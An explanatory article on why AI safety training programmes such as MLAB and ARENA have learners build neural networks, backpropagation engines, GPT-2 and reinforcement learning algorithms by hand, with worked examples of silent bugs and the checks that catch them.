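# Implementing neural networks from scratch as training for AI safety researchers

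## What counts as building a neural network from scratch, and why do safety programmes teach it?

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it consists of experiments on neural networks, the kind of program behind current chatbots. People who want to run these experiments often prepare by writing neural networks themselves, spending days or weeks coding components that they could get from free software with a single line of code. These exercises are a regular part of two bootcamps, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) and the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA). "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Other learners do similar exercises alone.

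Programmers use the phrase "from scratch" loosely. A learner who builds a neural network from scratch writes some of the software and borrows the rest, and what the exercise can teach depends on which parts the learner writes.

### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Its input is numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes that stand for words. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in a series of stages called layers, with a simple non-linear step between one layer and the next. Its output is also numbers, such as a probability for each possible next word. The multipliers and added constants are the network's parameters, or weights. They usually start out random, and training adjusts them.

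The smallest useful example is prediction = w × x + b, with two parameters, w and b. Suppose that for x = 2 the right answer is 7, and that the parameters start at w = 1 and b = 0. The prediction is then 2, which is off by 5. Training needs a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the network is. A common choice is the squared error, which here is 25. Raising w from 1 to 1.001 lowers the loss by about 0.02, a rate of about −20 per unit of w. The same calculation for b gives −10. The gradient is the list of these rates, one per parameter. Nerrise (2026), in slides for a Stanford course, explains that it shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the loss.

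Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, w rises to 1.2 and b to 0.1. The prediction becomes 2.5 and the loss drops to 20.25. Training repeats this step on successive batches of examples. A language model trains the same way, except that its loss depends on the probability it gave to the actual next word.

Estimating the gradient by nudging parameters one at a time takes an extra run of the network for each parameter, which is manageable for two parameters but impractical for millions. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. It starts at the loss and works back towards the input, applying the chain rule, the calculus rule for how a change passes through a sequence of steps.

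Hardly anyone writes this code for everyday work, because a framework handles it. These courses use PyTorch, which provides tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions), fast arithmetic on them, and ready-made layers and update rules. Its most important feature is automatic differentiation, which records a calculation and performs backpropagation on it. The user writes the forward calculation, calls one function, and gets a gradient for every parameter.

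### Four levels

A learner can decline any of the things a framework supplies and write it instead. That gives "from scratch" at least four meanings.

| Level | What the learner writes | What the learner still borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | Every addition and multiplication in the network, and backpropagation through them | Python and its arithmetic |
| Arrays | Backpropagation through whole matrices, then layers and updates | Fast array arithmetic, for example from the NumPy library |
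| Tensors without layers | The layers: their parameters and the calculation each one performs | PyTorch's tensors and automatic differentiation |
| Ready-made layers | The training loop: feed in a batch, compute the loss, update the parameters | The layers and automatic differentiation, often the update rule too |

The standard plain-numbers exercise comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. His *micrograd* (2020) breaks each neuron into individual additions and multiplications, builds a graph of them, and works backwards through the graph to find the gradient. The engine takes about 100 lines of Python, and a small neural-network library on top of it takes another 50, which is enough to train a small network to sort points into two classes. Micrograd is far too slow for anything large, so the online course chapter *From Micrograd to PyTorch* moves from single numbers to tensors.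 Boston University also teaches the exercise outside a safety programme, in *NN II*, an ordinary lecture on neural networks. The lecture presents an engine of about 63 lines modelled on Karpathy's and then shows how closely its training loop resembles PyTorch's.

ARENA's backpropagation exercise is one level up, at arrays. *Arena stuff* (2024), a copy of the opening chapter's code posted by a learner, rrampage, defines its arrays as NumPy arrays, so NumPy supplies matrix multiplication but learners have to write the rules for gradients. MLAB's counterpart, in which participants wrote a simple clone of part of PyTorch, seems to belong at the same level. The wording of such exercises can mislead. *A Neural Net from the Foundations*, a chapter in the book from the online course fast.ai, opens by promising to build everything from scratch using only basic indexing into a tensor, but the tensor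 itself comes from PyTorch.

Most of the exercises that recreate well-known models belong to the level of tensors without layers. Redwood Research's call for the second MLAB (2022) lists what the first group built: ResNet, an image-recognition network, with every layer written by hand, and then the language models BERT, from Google, and GPT-2, from OpenAI. For ResNet and BERT, participants finished by loading the real model's published parameters into their own version. This checks the learner's work, since the parameters only give sensible outputs if the learner's layers do the same arithmetic as the originals. It also means that someone can "build BERT from scratch" without training it.

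At the level of ready-made layers, learners write the procedure around the network. Reinforcement learning exercises, in which a program improves by trial and error, are mostly at this level, because their networks tend to be small and standard while the algorithm is intricate. MLAB also had participants write gradient descent and several of its variants instead of using the framework's versions.

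Two MLAB exercises fall outside the scale. Participants began by writing a renderer, a program that draws three-dimensional scenes, purely to practise array programming. On an optional day, they wrote CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, and compared their speed with PyTorch's. Writing micrograd involves none of this GPU programming.

Courses also do not teach these levels in order. Rio P (2023) announced a two-week version of MLAB for about ten people in Oxford, with a plan for each day. Participants would practise PyTorch on the renderer on the first day, build ResNet on the second, and go down a level on the third to write a backpropagation framework. One day was set aside for GPT, including the code for sampling text from it, and three of the ten days for interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Counted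 narrowly, the "from scratch" part made up about three days of the plan.

### From Spinning Up to ARENA

The lineage starts with OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL* (2018), a free course released that November on deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning that uses neural networks. People had kept asking OpenAI, "If I want to contribute to AI safety, how do I get started?" OpenAI expected deep reinforcement learning to be central to powerful AI, so safety methods would have to work with it. Newcomers were struggling to learn it because papers left out design details and the public code was hard to read. To help them, OpenAI released short, self-contained versions of six algorithms, with almost no shared code between them, and used the material in its Scholars and Fellows training programmes.

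In *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, the essay that accompanied the course, Achiam (2018) told readers to write their own implementations of as many of the core algorithms as they could, aiming for the shortest correct version of each. He called this "by far the best way" to understand them, and estimated that the simplest would take about 80 lines and the rest a few hundred. Reimplementation also served as a test of aptitude at the time. In the personal write-up *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up*, one learner said the decision to begin came from a podcast on which the researcher Daniel Ziegler described spending six weeks full-time reading and implementing papers before he got a job at OpenAI.

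MLAB turned the exercises into an in-person bootcamp. Redwood Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, ran it with Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports projects in the same community. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, co-founder of the coding school App Academy. In Redwood's first call for applicants (2021), the organisers expected about 20 people, but the bootcamp opened in January 2022 with 28. A second run followed in August 2022, for which Redwood planned on about 40 participants programming in pairs for eight hours a day. Redwood lists both runs on its own page and no plans for another.

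Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, wrote a deep learning curriculum of papers and exercises centred on language models. Its listing on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, suggests that he created it around mid-2022, after the first MLAB. O'Rourke and McDougall (2023), reporting on ARENA's second run, credit Hilton's curriculum, MLAB and feedback from the first run as its sources. The second run lasted six weeks in London, with five days on basics including backpropagation, eight on transformers (the design behind current language models) and interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning, four on large-scale training, and a project at the end.

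ARENA has since become the main surviving branch, and it scheduled its ninth run for 5 October to 6 November 2026. Its contents have changed over time. According to the call for January 2026, the programme includes a chapter on evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) alongside transformers and reinforcement learning. The opening week on neural-network fundamentals is optional for people who already know the material, though the organisers still recommend attending. In January 2025, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) started a two-week version of ARENA called the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx). Participants build the small version of GPT-2 and replicate a paper or two, with only a brief introduction to reinforcement learning. OAISI (2026) announced a fourth run for that summer.

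### The reasons the designers gave

Redwood's stated aim for MLAB was to teach the machine learning skills most relevant to the alignment research that it thought would do most to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent. It chose to teach these skills through small implementations instead of having people read papers or replicate whole papers at once. In the second call, Shlegeris argued that small, carefully ordered exercises let people learn much faster because they bring "way faster feedback loops". Someone who writes one layer finds out within minutes whether it works, while someone who replicates a paper may find out only after weeks and then not know which part went wrong. Achiam had given a similar warning about beginners who start with systems that have too many parts. The argument is plausible, but Shlegeris presented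 it as his belief and offered no comparison with people who had learned by other methods.

Participants in the first run were surprised at how little of the main curriculum concerned alignment. Shlegeris replied that alignment research on machine learning systems "basically just requires the same skills" as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems and apply the knowledge later. He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought worth stressing throughout. When asked how far the curriculum differed from the ideal one for machine learning jobs outside Redwood, he said it was not that different. If he is right, a good general machine learning course should serve a future safety researcher nearly as well, and the special benefits of a safety bootcamp come from the other participants, the pace and the interpretability days.

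Redwood also recommended MLAB to people with no plans to do applied work. Shlegeris guessed that it was a good use of time for many people who intend to do theoretical alignment research, or other work where knowing about machine learning techniques helps. Rio P repeated the point for Oxford. In 2018, OpenAI had made the broader but weaker claim that people in professions far from engineering would need to learn enough about the technology to make informed decisions, and that several pieces of Spinning Up would help them. That claim is easy to accept, since an introduction to terminology could be enough to help. Redwood's recommendation depends on theorists gaining something from writing GPT-2 that they would not get from carefully reading someone else's implementation. The only evidence Redwood gave for this was participants' general surprise at how useful the implementation work had been.

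ARENA's organisers used both arguments. O'Rourke and McDougall called hands-on engineering experience a massive bottleneck for starting a career in AI safety. After some participants complained that ready-made libraries had hidden details they needed in the later chapters, the two planned to have people implement more from scratch in those chapters, "in order to properly build understanding".

All of these designers favour some form of bottom-up teaching, in which students learn the parts first and then assemble them into a working system. Top-down teaching, the approach of fast.ai, starts with a working system and explains its parts later. MLAB was not purely bottom-up, because its participants used PyTorch for two days before they rebuilt a piece of it.

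The case for the exercises rests on several claims, and evidence on one does not settle the others. The first is that writing a transformer teaches something that lasts, which might be false despite the feedback loops. The second is that it teaches what safety research needs. The exercises might teach a great deal about transformers but little that safety researchers use, if their days go to designing experiments and reading results. Both claims might also have been true in 2022 and matter less now that AI assistants have improved. Redwood wrote its reasons before ChatGPT came out, when nobody could count on an AI assistant to produce a correct attention layer on request.

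## What does a learner do when building backpropagation and a transformer by hand?

Most of these programmes share two exercises. In one, learners write the software for backpropagation. In the other, they write the layers of a language model in PyTorch and leave the gradients to its automatic differentiation. Both programs are short. Karpathy's microgpt, published in February 2026, implements backpropagation and a language model in a single file. Julio, in *Demystifying AI*, counts about 200 lines of Python that train and run a small GPT and import only three standard modules. The exercises still take days, partly because many possible mistakes are silent errors, which make the result wrong without stopping the program.

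### A backpropagation engine

Micrograd consists mostly of one kind of object, a Value. A Value holds a single number, such as a weight or the sum of two other Values, and that number's gradient, which starts at zero. To let the engine fill in the gradient later, it also holds a list of the Values that went into the calculation and a local derivative rule, a few lines of code that send the gradient back to those inputs. The list always links a result to its inputs, but its name varies. The code in *Building Autograd*, a blogger's version, stores the inputs as "children", while students doing the University of Illinois' *Machine Problem* store them as "parents".

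Python lets a class define what + and * do. The learner writes + so that it adds two numbers, records them as the inputs to the sum, and attaches the rule for passing gradients back through addition. Once * is written the same way, running an ordinary formula such as w * x + b also records the whole calculation.

The learner writes a short rule for passing gradients back through each operation the network uses. If an output is the sum of two inputs, it changes one for one with each of them, so each input receives the output's gradient unchanged. If an output is a × b, a small change in a changes the output by b times as much, so a receives the output's gradient multiplied by b, and b receives it multiplied by a.

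Suppose a model has w = 2 and b = 1, and is given one example with x = 3 and a correct answer of y = 5. The loss is (w × x + b − y)². The forward pass gives w × x = 6, a prediction of 7, an error of 2 and a loss of 4. The backward pass starts at the loss with a gradient of 1, because the loss changes one for one with itself.

| Quantity | Value | Gradient | How the engine gets the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
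| Loss | 4 | 1 | Starting point |
| Error | 2 | 4 | Squaring: 2 × 2 × 1 |
| Prediction | 7 | 4 | Subtraction leaves it unchanged |
| b | 1 | 4 | Addition leaves it unchanged |
| w × x | 6 | 4 | Addition leaves it unchanged |
| w | 2 | 12 | Multiplication: x × 4 |

The engine also computes gradients for x and y, but training doesn't use them because the data are fixed. With a step size of 0.01, w falls by 0.12 to 1.88 and b by 0.04 to 0.96. The prediction becomes 6.6, and the loss drops from 4 to 2.56.

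A learner can check the gradient of 12 without trusting the engine. Setting w to 2.001 gives a loss of 4.012009, and setting it to 1.999 gives 3.988009. Dividing the difference of 0.024 by the 0.002 change in w gives 12. This is the centred version of the nudging method, with one nudge in each direction. Purdue University's *Checking Your Derivatives* suggests nudges of about 0.00001. It treats a gradient as almost certainly correct if the relative error is below one part in 100 million, and as suspicious if the error is around one part in 100,000. Nudging is too slow for anything but tiny networks. Karpathy's tests for micrograd instead compare its gradients with PyTorch's.

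### Order, and the a × a mistake

The engine has to process the Values in the right order. Suppose s = w × x, t = s + 1 and loss = s × t, with w = 2 and x = 3, so that s = 6 and t = 7. The loss depends on s both directly and through t. The direct route contributes 7 to the gradient of s and the route through t contributes 6, for a total of 13, so the gradient of w should be 3 × 13 = 39. If the engine processes s before adding the 6 from t, w gets a gradient of only 3 × 7 = 21.

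Learners use a topological sort to make sure each Value has its whole gradient before it passes anything on. The sort lists every Value after all of its inputs, usually with a short recursive function that visits a Value's inputs before adding the Value itself. Backpropagation then goes through the list in reverse. *On Backprop Implementation* called this the most fascinating idea in Karpathy's lecture.

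A common mistake in this program is to have the multiplication rule overwrite each input's gradient instead of adding to it. Both versions give the right gradients in the table above, where every Value is used once, but only adding works for a × a. At a = 3 the derivative is 6, because each of the two inputs contributes 3. An engine that overwrites replaces the first 3 with the second and reports 3.

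An engine that overwrites gradients instead of adding them up doesn't crash, and training may even appear to work. If the learner codes the squared error as error × error, the overwriting halves every gradient in the example. The update then lowers the loss from 4 to 3.24 instead of 2.56, so a learner who looks only at the loss curve has no reason to suspect a bug.

Larger networks reuse values constantly. *MicroGPT Visualized* points out that several tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads) can use the same row of the embedding table, and the gradients from all of them must be added together. Reuse can also be easy to miss. When a learner adds a row of three constants to a table with two rows, NumPy repeats the row automatically. Each constant then affects two outputs, so the backward rule has to sum over the rows. A learner who rebuilt Karpathy's engine called the move from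 single numbers to arrays "engineering, not concept". That is fair, but the a × a mistake recurs with arrays in a form that is harder to see.

Because the engine adds gradients together, it must also reset them to zero before the next update. If the learner forgets this step, each update uses the sum of all the gradients so far. In the example, the loss after successive updates is then 2.56, 0.77, 0.0003 and 0.83, and it keeps swinging. With the reset, the loss falls more slowly but steadily, from 2.56 to 1.64, 1.05 and 0.67. For the first three updates, the broken program's loss is equal to or lower than the correct version's. *Transformer Lens*, a software engineer's account of a beginner's build, describes making this mistake and needing a couple of rounds of debugging to get the loss to fall steadily.

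Karpathy also teaches a version of the exercise in which learners write no engine. In one lecture described on *zero to hero*, the page for his video course, they derive every gradient of a small language model by hand, on whole arrays, from the loss back through two layers and a normalising step to the embedding table. According to the syllabus on Class Central's *Building Makemore*, learners first work through every tiny step, then derive compact formulas for the loss and the normalising step, and finally combine them. In the tutorial *MicroGPT Visualized*, the hand-derived version needs about 40 lines of gradient code, compared with one line with an engine, and each new layer needs a new derivation. The hand-derived version runs faster in plain Python, but that isn't a reason to choose it.

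### Does backpropagation leak?

Karpathy argues for doing this work because backpropagation is a "leaky abstraction". An abstraction lets people use something without knowing how it works, and it leaks when they need to know anyway. Programmers know the term from Joel on Software's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002). Its main example is TCP, the internet protocol that supposedly guarantees delivery of a message. TCP can't deliver a message if the cable is severed, and an overloaded connection makes everything slow for reasons TCP hides.

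Karpathy called backpropagation a "leaky abstraction" in his 2016 essay *Yes you should understand backprop*. In his 2019 guide, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, he extended the claim to neural network training in general and wrote that people who use the technology without understanding it "are likely to fail". Libraries advertise training in 30 lines of code, which encourages people to expect an error message when they make a mistake, as they would with a web request. But a neural network with a mistake in it usually trains anyway and, in his words, will "silently work a bit worse".

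The rules in a backpropagation engine show how such a leak happens. Many networks use a step called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its local derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Google warns on the *best practices* page of its machine learning course that a unit whose input falls below zero can get stuck. The unit outputs zero and no gradient flows back through it, so the weights behind it may never change enough to make it active again. Google also warns about large weights, which make the gradients of early layers the product of many large terms. If each of 20 layers doubles the gradient, the first layer receives one about a million times too big. A learner who writes the ReLU rule codes the zero derivative that causes the first problem, and can calculate the second by hand.

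Karpathy's list of silent errors gives weaker support to the case for writing an engine. One of the errors does follow from the rules of backpropagation. People who mean to limit the size of the gradient sometimes limit the loss by mistake. The loss is then constant above the limit, so its derivative is zero and the examples that the network gets most wrong have no effect on training. His other examples include flipping images without flipping their labels, reusing a pretrained model without the data average it expects, and choosing a bad learning rate. Someone who has written micrograd has no special advantage in finding those. Karpathy said that the trouble went well beyond backpropagation.

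The LessWrong post *neural networks as non leaky mathematical abstraction*, however, argues that people can combine neural network building blocks without understanding their insides. It contrasts these blocks with the summation sign, which helps only people who already understand what it abbreviates. Hanna (2023) told students in a University of Wisconsin-Madison machine learning course to use existing libraries, and his slides, *Practical Tips when Training Neural Networks*, describe backpropagation as "not worth implementing" from scratch. He was advising people who want a trained network, and he is clearly right for them, since PyTorch's version is faster and better tested. That doesn't settle whether writing an engine once is good practice. Karpathy argues from experience in the recipe and does not compare people who wrote an engine with people who read a good explanation of one. The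 dead ReLU takes a paragraph to explain, so a reader could plausibly understand it without writing any code.

### A transformer, one array at a time

The transformer exercise is mainly an exercise in keeping track of shapes. The usual target is GPT-2 small, the smallest of the models that OpenAI released under the GPT-2 name in 2019. Suppose the model reads a batch of 8 texts, each 100 tokens long. The learner has to write code that takes the data through these shapes:

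| Stage | Shape of the array |
|---|---|
| Token numbers | 8 × 100 |
| Embeddings | 8 × 100 × 768 |
| Queries, keys and values (each), in 12 heads | 8 × 12 × 100 × 64 |
| Attention weights | 8 × 12 × 100 × 100 |
| Attention output | 8 × 100 × 768 |
| Middle of the feed-forward layer | 8 × 100 × 3,072 |
| Feed-forward output | 8 × 100 × 768 |
| Scores for the next token | 8 × 100 × 50,257 |

A separate program, the tokenizer, has already split the text into tokens and numbered them. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Learners usually take an existing tokenizer, and Karpathy covers it in a separate lecture. The embedding step looks up each token's number in a table with 50,257 rows, each a list of 768 numbers. It then adds a second list of 768 numbers that depends only on the token's position. GPT-2 has 1,024 of these position lists, so it can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

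The learner next implements attention, which lets each token gather information from other tokens. The code multiplies each token's 768 numbers by each of three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information that would be useful to a token, the key represents the information the token contains, and the value is the information it passes on. To score how much one token attends to another, the code multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It then divides the score by the square root of the key's length (a square root of 8 for keys of 64 numbers) so that scores don't grow too large. Softmax turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The token receives the average of the values, weighted by these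 results.

The attention weights have an unusual shape, with two axes that both run along the text. *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes*, a blog post that annotates code based on ARENA's, explains that one axis is for the query token and the other is for the key token. Both have length 100 in this code, so confusing them produces no error message.

During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, so attention at each position must not use later tokens. Suppose the text is "The cat sat" and the model is predicting "sat" from the position of "cat". The attention scores there are 1 for "The", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "sat". The causal mask replaces the score of every later token with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. The code in course notes from San Diego State University applies the mask in one line. The powers of e for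 the two remaining scores are 2.72 and 7.39, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.27 for "The" and 0.73 for "cat".

If the learner forgets the mask, "sat" keeps its score of 0. Because e⁰ = 1, the weights become 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Even a 9 per cent weight on "sat" gives the model information about the token it is supposed to predict, and gradient descent strengthens anything that lowers the loss. Training raises the scores of later tokens, and the network learns to copy them. The training loss falls far below what a correctly masked model could reach. The loss on held-out text falls too, because the same faulty code computes it. The fault shows up when the model generates text, because there is no next token to copy yet.

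A subtler mistake is to mask "sat" after the softmax, by setting its weight to zero, instead of before it. That removes "sat" from the average, but the other two weights stay at 0.24 and 0.67, so the weights no longer add up to 1.

GPT-2 small runs 12 of these attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own 64-number queries, keys and values. Since 12 × 64 = 768, learners usually compute all the queries with one large matrix and then cut the result into 12 pieces. PyTorch has one command that swaps two axes of an array and another that only relabels its shape, and using the wrong one here causes another silent error. For example, two tokens with two numbers each, (1, 2) and (3, 4), might be divided between two heads. Swapping the axes gives the first head 1 and 3, one number from each token. Relabelling gives it 1 and 2, both from the first token. Both results are two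 by two, so PyTorch raises no error. Karpathy described a related bug that mixes information between different texts in a batch, and noted that the network will usually still train because it learns to ignore data from the other texts.

After attention, the code joins the heads' outputs back into 768 numbers per token, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to what the token held before. Because every layer adds to these numbers instead of replacing them, each token carries a running total through the network, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, shrinks them back to 768, and adds the result to the stream. A normalising step, LayerNorm, rescales the numbers before the attention layer and again before the feed-forward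 layer. The two layers and their LayerNorms make up a block, and GPT-2 small has 12 blocks in a row. A last matrix turns each token's 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, one for each token that could come next.

### Counting parameters and loading the real ones

A learner can check the finished model against a known total. GPT-2 small has 124,439,808 parameters, and the shapes account for every one of them:

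| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Queries, keys and values, per block | 3 × (768 × 768 + 768) | 1,771,776 |
| Matrix that rejoins the heads, per block | 768 × 768 + 768 | 590,592 |
| Feed-forward layer, per block | (768 × 3,072 + 3,072) + (3,072 × 768 + 768) | 4,722,432 |
| Two LayerNorms, per block | 2 × (768 + 768) | 3,072 |
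| All 12 blocks | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| Final LayerNorm | 768 + 768 | 1,536 |
| **Total** | | **124,439,808** |

The single 768s and 3,072s are biases, the added constants that accompany most matrices. The output matrix does not appear because GPT-2 reuses the token embedding table in its place. A learner who creates a separate one ends up with 163,037,184 parameters. The total also includes 1,536 parameters from the last LayerNorm, which are easy to leave out. *GPT-2 implementation* lists this LayerNorm among GPT-2's changes from the original transformer.

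A matching parameter count is some reassurance, but a model could have the wrong causal mask, scaling and number of heads and still match exactly. The causal mask and the division of attention scores by 8 have no parameters, and six heads of 128 numbers need as many parameters as twelve heads of 64.

Loading the published parameters, as MLAB's participants did for ResNet and BERT, is a much harder test. In *building gpt 2 from scratch mechanistic interpretability view*, a blog tutorial, the learner copies the parameters from a reference version by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then runs a few prompts through both models and compares the predicted next tokens. The learner's parts need the same shapes as the reference and generally the same names, so *Transformer block*, a tutorial by the software company Modular, copies four names exactly from the standard library's GPT-2. If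 the mask is missing or the attention heads are scrambled, the model will produce nonsense instead of fluent English.

The test is stricter if the learner compares all 50,257 scores instead of only the predicted next word. GPT-2 uses an approximate formula for GELU, and a learner who uses the exact one will probably still predict the same next word for most prompts, but comparing all the scores would reveal the difference. Even a perfect match checks only the forward calculation. That may be why the study guide arena-in-12-weeks' *Transformers from scratch*, which works through ARENA's chapter, adds a separate step in which learners train a smaller model and generate text with it.

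### Which check finds which mistake

Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* recommends quick checks to run before any serious training, and several of them suit a hand-built transformer. An untrained model should assign about equal probability to all 50,257 tokens, so its loss should start near the natural logarithm of 50,257, about 10.8. A correctly implemented model should also be able to memorise a tiny batch, perhaps two examples, with its loss on that batch falling almost to zero. Hanna gave his students the same advice.

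Another of Karpathy's checks uses gradients to find unintended dependencies. The learner treats the output at one position as the loss and runs backpropagation to the input embeddings. A non-zero gradient shows that the output depends on that input. If the output at "cat" has a non-zero gradient for the later word "sat", the mask is missing. The same check, run on the output for one text in a batch, finds information leaking in from the other texts.

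| Check | Mistakes it finds | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Centred differences | Wrong derivative rules, overwritten gradients | Any mistake in the forward calculation, since the gradients of a wrong formula can be perfectly correct |
| Starting loss near 10.8 | Badly scaled starting weights | A missing mask |
| Memorising two examples | Updates that do not reach the parameters | A missing mask, which only makes memorising easier |
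| Tracing the gradient back from one output | A missing mask, texts mixed together in a batch | Wrong details inside a layer |
| Parameter count | Missing or wrongly sized parts | The mask, the number of heads, swapped axes |
| Published parameters | Almost any difference in the forward calculation | Mistakes in the training loop, such as gradients that nobody resets |

Karpathy also advised writing the slow version with explicit loops first, then removing one loop at a time while checking that the answer stays the same. For attention, that means computing one head for one text, then all 12 heads, then the whole batch. The slow version gives the learner an answer to compare with when no published model exists.

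One bug on Karpathy's list is an off-by-one error that feeds a language model the very token it should predict. Creating nearly the same situation on purpose can help test training code. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b* (2026), the blogger Giles Thomas describes testing his code on a model that only had to return its input unchanged. If the program cannot learn to repeat "The fat cat sat on the mat", the fault is probably in the training code, since the task is trivial.

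### Starter code, tests and solutions

Few learners start with an empty file. Courses supply part of the program, and how much they supply varies a lot. In the University of Illinois' *MP06*, a transformer assignment, students complete five functions in a prepared file, including one that creates the causal mask and another that performs attention. They can run visible tests on their own computers before they submit. *Assignment 1*, from a 2025 course on the systems behind language models, gives students the name, inputs and output of each function in its backpropagation task. It also tells them how to do the topological sort, down to which end of the list to add each item to. Students who follow this hint will get the order right, but they may not have asked why it matters.

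Stored answers are the strongest form of help. The listing *spring2024 assignment1 basics* shows that the files for a 2024 Stanford assignment include queries, keys, values and a mask, along with the output a correct attention function should produce from them. The files also include weights and expected outputs for a single transformer block and for the whole model. A student who forgets to apply the mask finds out within seconds, when a test fails.

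This is the quick feedback that Redwood wanted from small exercises, and it probably helps people write correct code sooner. It also exposes errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. The beginner in *Transformer Lens* found most mistakes by running the tutorial's tests for each layer, but found the forgotten reset only during training, after the layer tests were done. Starter code also comes with decisions already made that someone has to make in a new project: how to divide the program into functions, what shape each array should have, and what would count as evidence that a part works.

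Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, used less help. *Building a transformer from scratch* describes how he and his girlfriend built several small transformers in PyTorch to test their own readiness for safety work. They could read papers, watch videos and use tutorials without code. They could not look at the source code of any transformer or attention mechanism before trying to write it themselves, though they could look briefly after a real failure. They used PyTorch's embedding, linear and LayerNorm layers. Once their attention code produced the same output as PyTorch's for the same input, they could use PyTorch's instead.

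That comparison was fiddly because PyTorch gives its layers random starting weights, so they had to set the weights by hand before the outputs could match. PyTorch also rearranges arrays internally, so a correct version could still give different numbers. Their first models were too small, and they found that making them larger hardly slowed training, because most of the computation was in the final layer. Hobbhahn suggested 5 to 10 hours for attention and one block, 5 for a text classifier, and 5 to 10 each for small versions of BERT and GPT. That comes to 20 to 35 hours, though he stressed that he did not know whether his numbers were long or short. He thought how difficult the work felt was more informative. Someone who felt very comfortable might apply for a technical alignment job, and someone who struggled might study a bit longer first.

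One commenter called the ban on language-model code "dumb" for architectures that lack the transformer's main ideas. The ban matters less than the standard for success, which was only that the model be clearly better than random. Hobbhahn checked this partly by comparing the trained network's test loss with an untrained network's, and a GPT with no mask would easily pass that test. His comparison of the attention code with PyTorch's is safer, provided both implementations use a mask.

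After building a language model by following a book, Thomas built GPT-2 again from his own notes, without the book or his earlier code. He also switched frameworks, from PyTorch to JAX, so that he could not reproduce half-remembered lines. After a first build that shows the learner can follow a tutorial, a rebuild from notes shows how much they remember.

### What finishing requires

To match PyTorch's gradients, an engine must use the correct derivative for each operation, add up the gradients when a value is used more than once, and process the operations in the right order. The mathematics is modest. Karpathy's opening lecture assumes basic Python and a vague memory of school calculus. If the course supplies the function outlines and explains the topological sort that orders the operations, the learner writes only the derivative rules and one loop.

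Building a GPT-2 that reproduces the published model's scores requires close attention to shapes and details, but no calculus, because PyTorch computes the gradients. A learner can also build it without knowing the reasons for its design. *GPT-2 implementation* puts LayerNorm in its new position but notes that the reason for the move was unclear. Some of the effort is not about neural networks. In *Transformer Lens*, an experienced programmer who was new to PyTorch spent a good deal of time installing libraries and getting used to a compact notation for multiplying arrays.

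Training a small model from random weights requires a working training loop and correctly aligned targets, and a falling loss is only weak evidence that the learner has either. Learners have to find silent errors on their own only when nobody has supplied the answers. In a well-tested course, they can finish without ever having to question a suspiciously low loss.

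## What does implementing reinforcement learning algorithms add?

In reinforcement learning, learners run into silent errors again, with fewer ways to catch them. A learner who has built GPT-2 can quickly check the code by loading the published parameters, but reinforcement learning has no equivalent test. The agent generates its own training data as it learns, so two correct programs can reach very different scores. The loss is also a poor guide to how well the agent is doing.

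### Policy, reward, return and advantage

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, inside an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, a number determined by rules the task's designer set. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes those probabilities.

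The return is the total reward from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before it, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 100.

The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the agent's average from that state. If the agent averages a return of 10 from a state and one action led to 12, that action's advantage is 2. Nobody knows the true average, so many algorithms train a second network, the value network, to estimate it.

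### From policy gradients to deep Q-learning

Besides PyTorch's layers and automatic differentiation, learners usually borrow the environment, from a library such as OpenAI's Gym.

Many people start with the policy gradient. The program plays for a while, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and adjusts the parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The gradient is the average of ∇ log π(a | s) × A, where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, A is the advantage, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters.

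Suppose an agent chooses between left and right with equal probability, using a softmax over two scores that both start at 0. It goes right, and the advantage is +2. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the score for right by 0.1 and lowers the score for left by 0.1, so the probability of going right rises from 0.50 to 0.55. With an advantage of −2, that probability would fall to 0.45.

The learner codes log π(a | s) × A and lets PyTorch differentiate it. That expression has the right gradient, but its value is a poor measure of the agent's performance because it depends on which actions the agent sampled. It can improve while the agent gets worse, so the loss curve, a weak check in the transformer exercise, is almost useless here.

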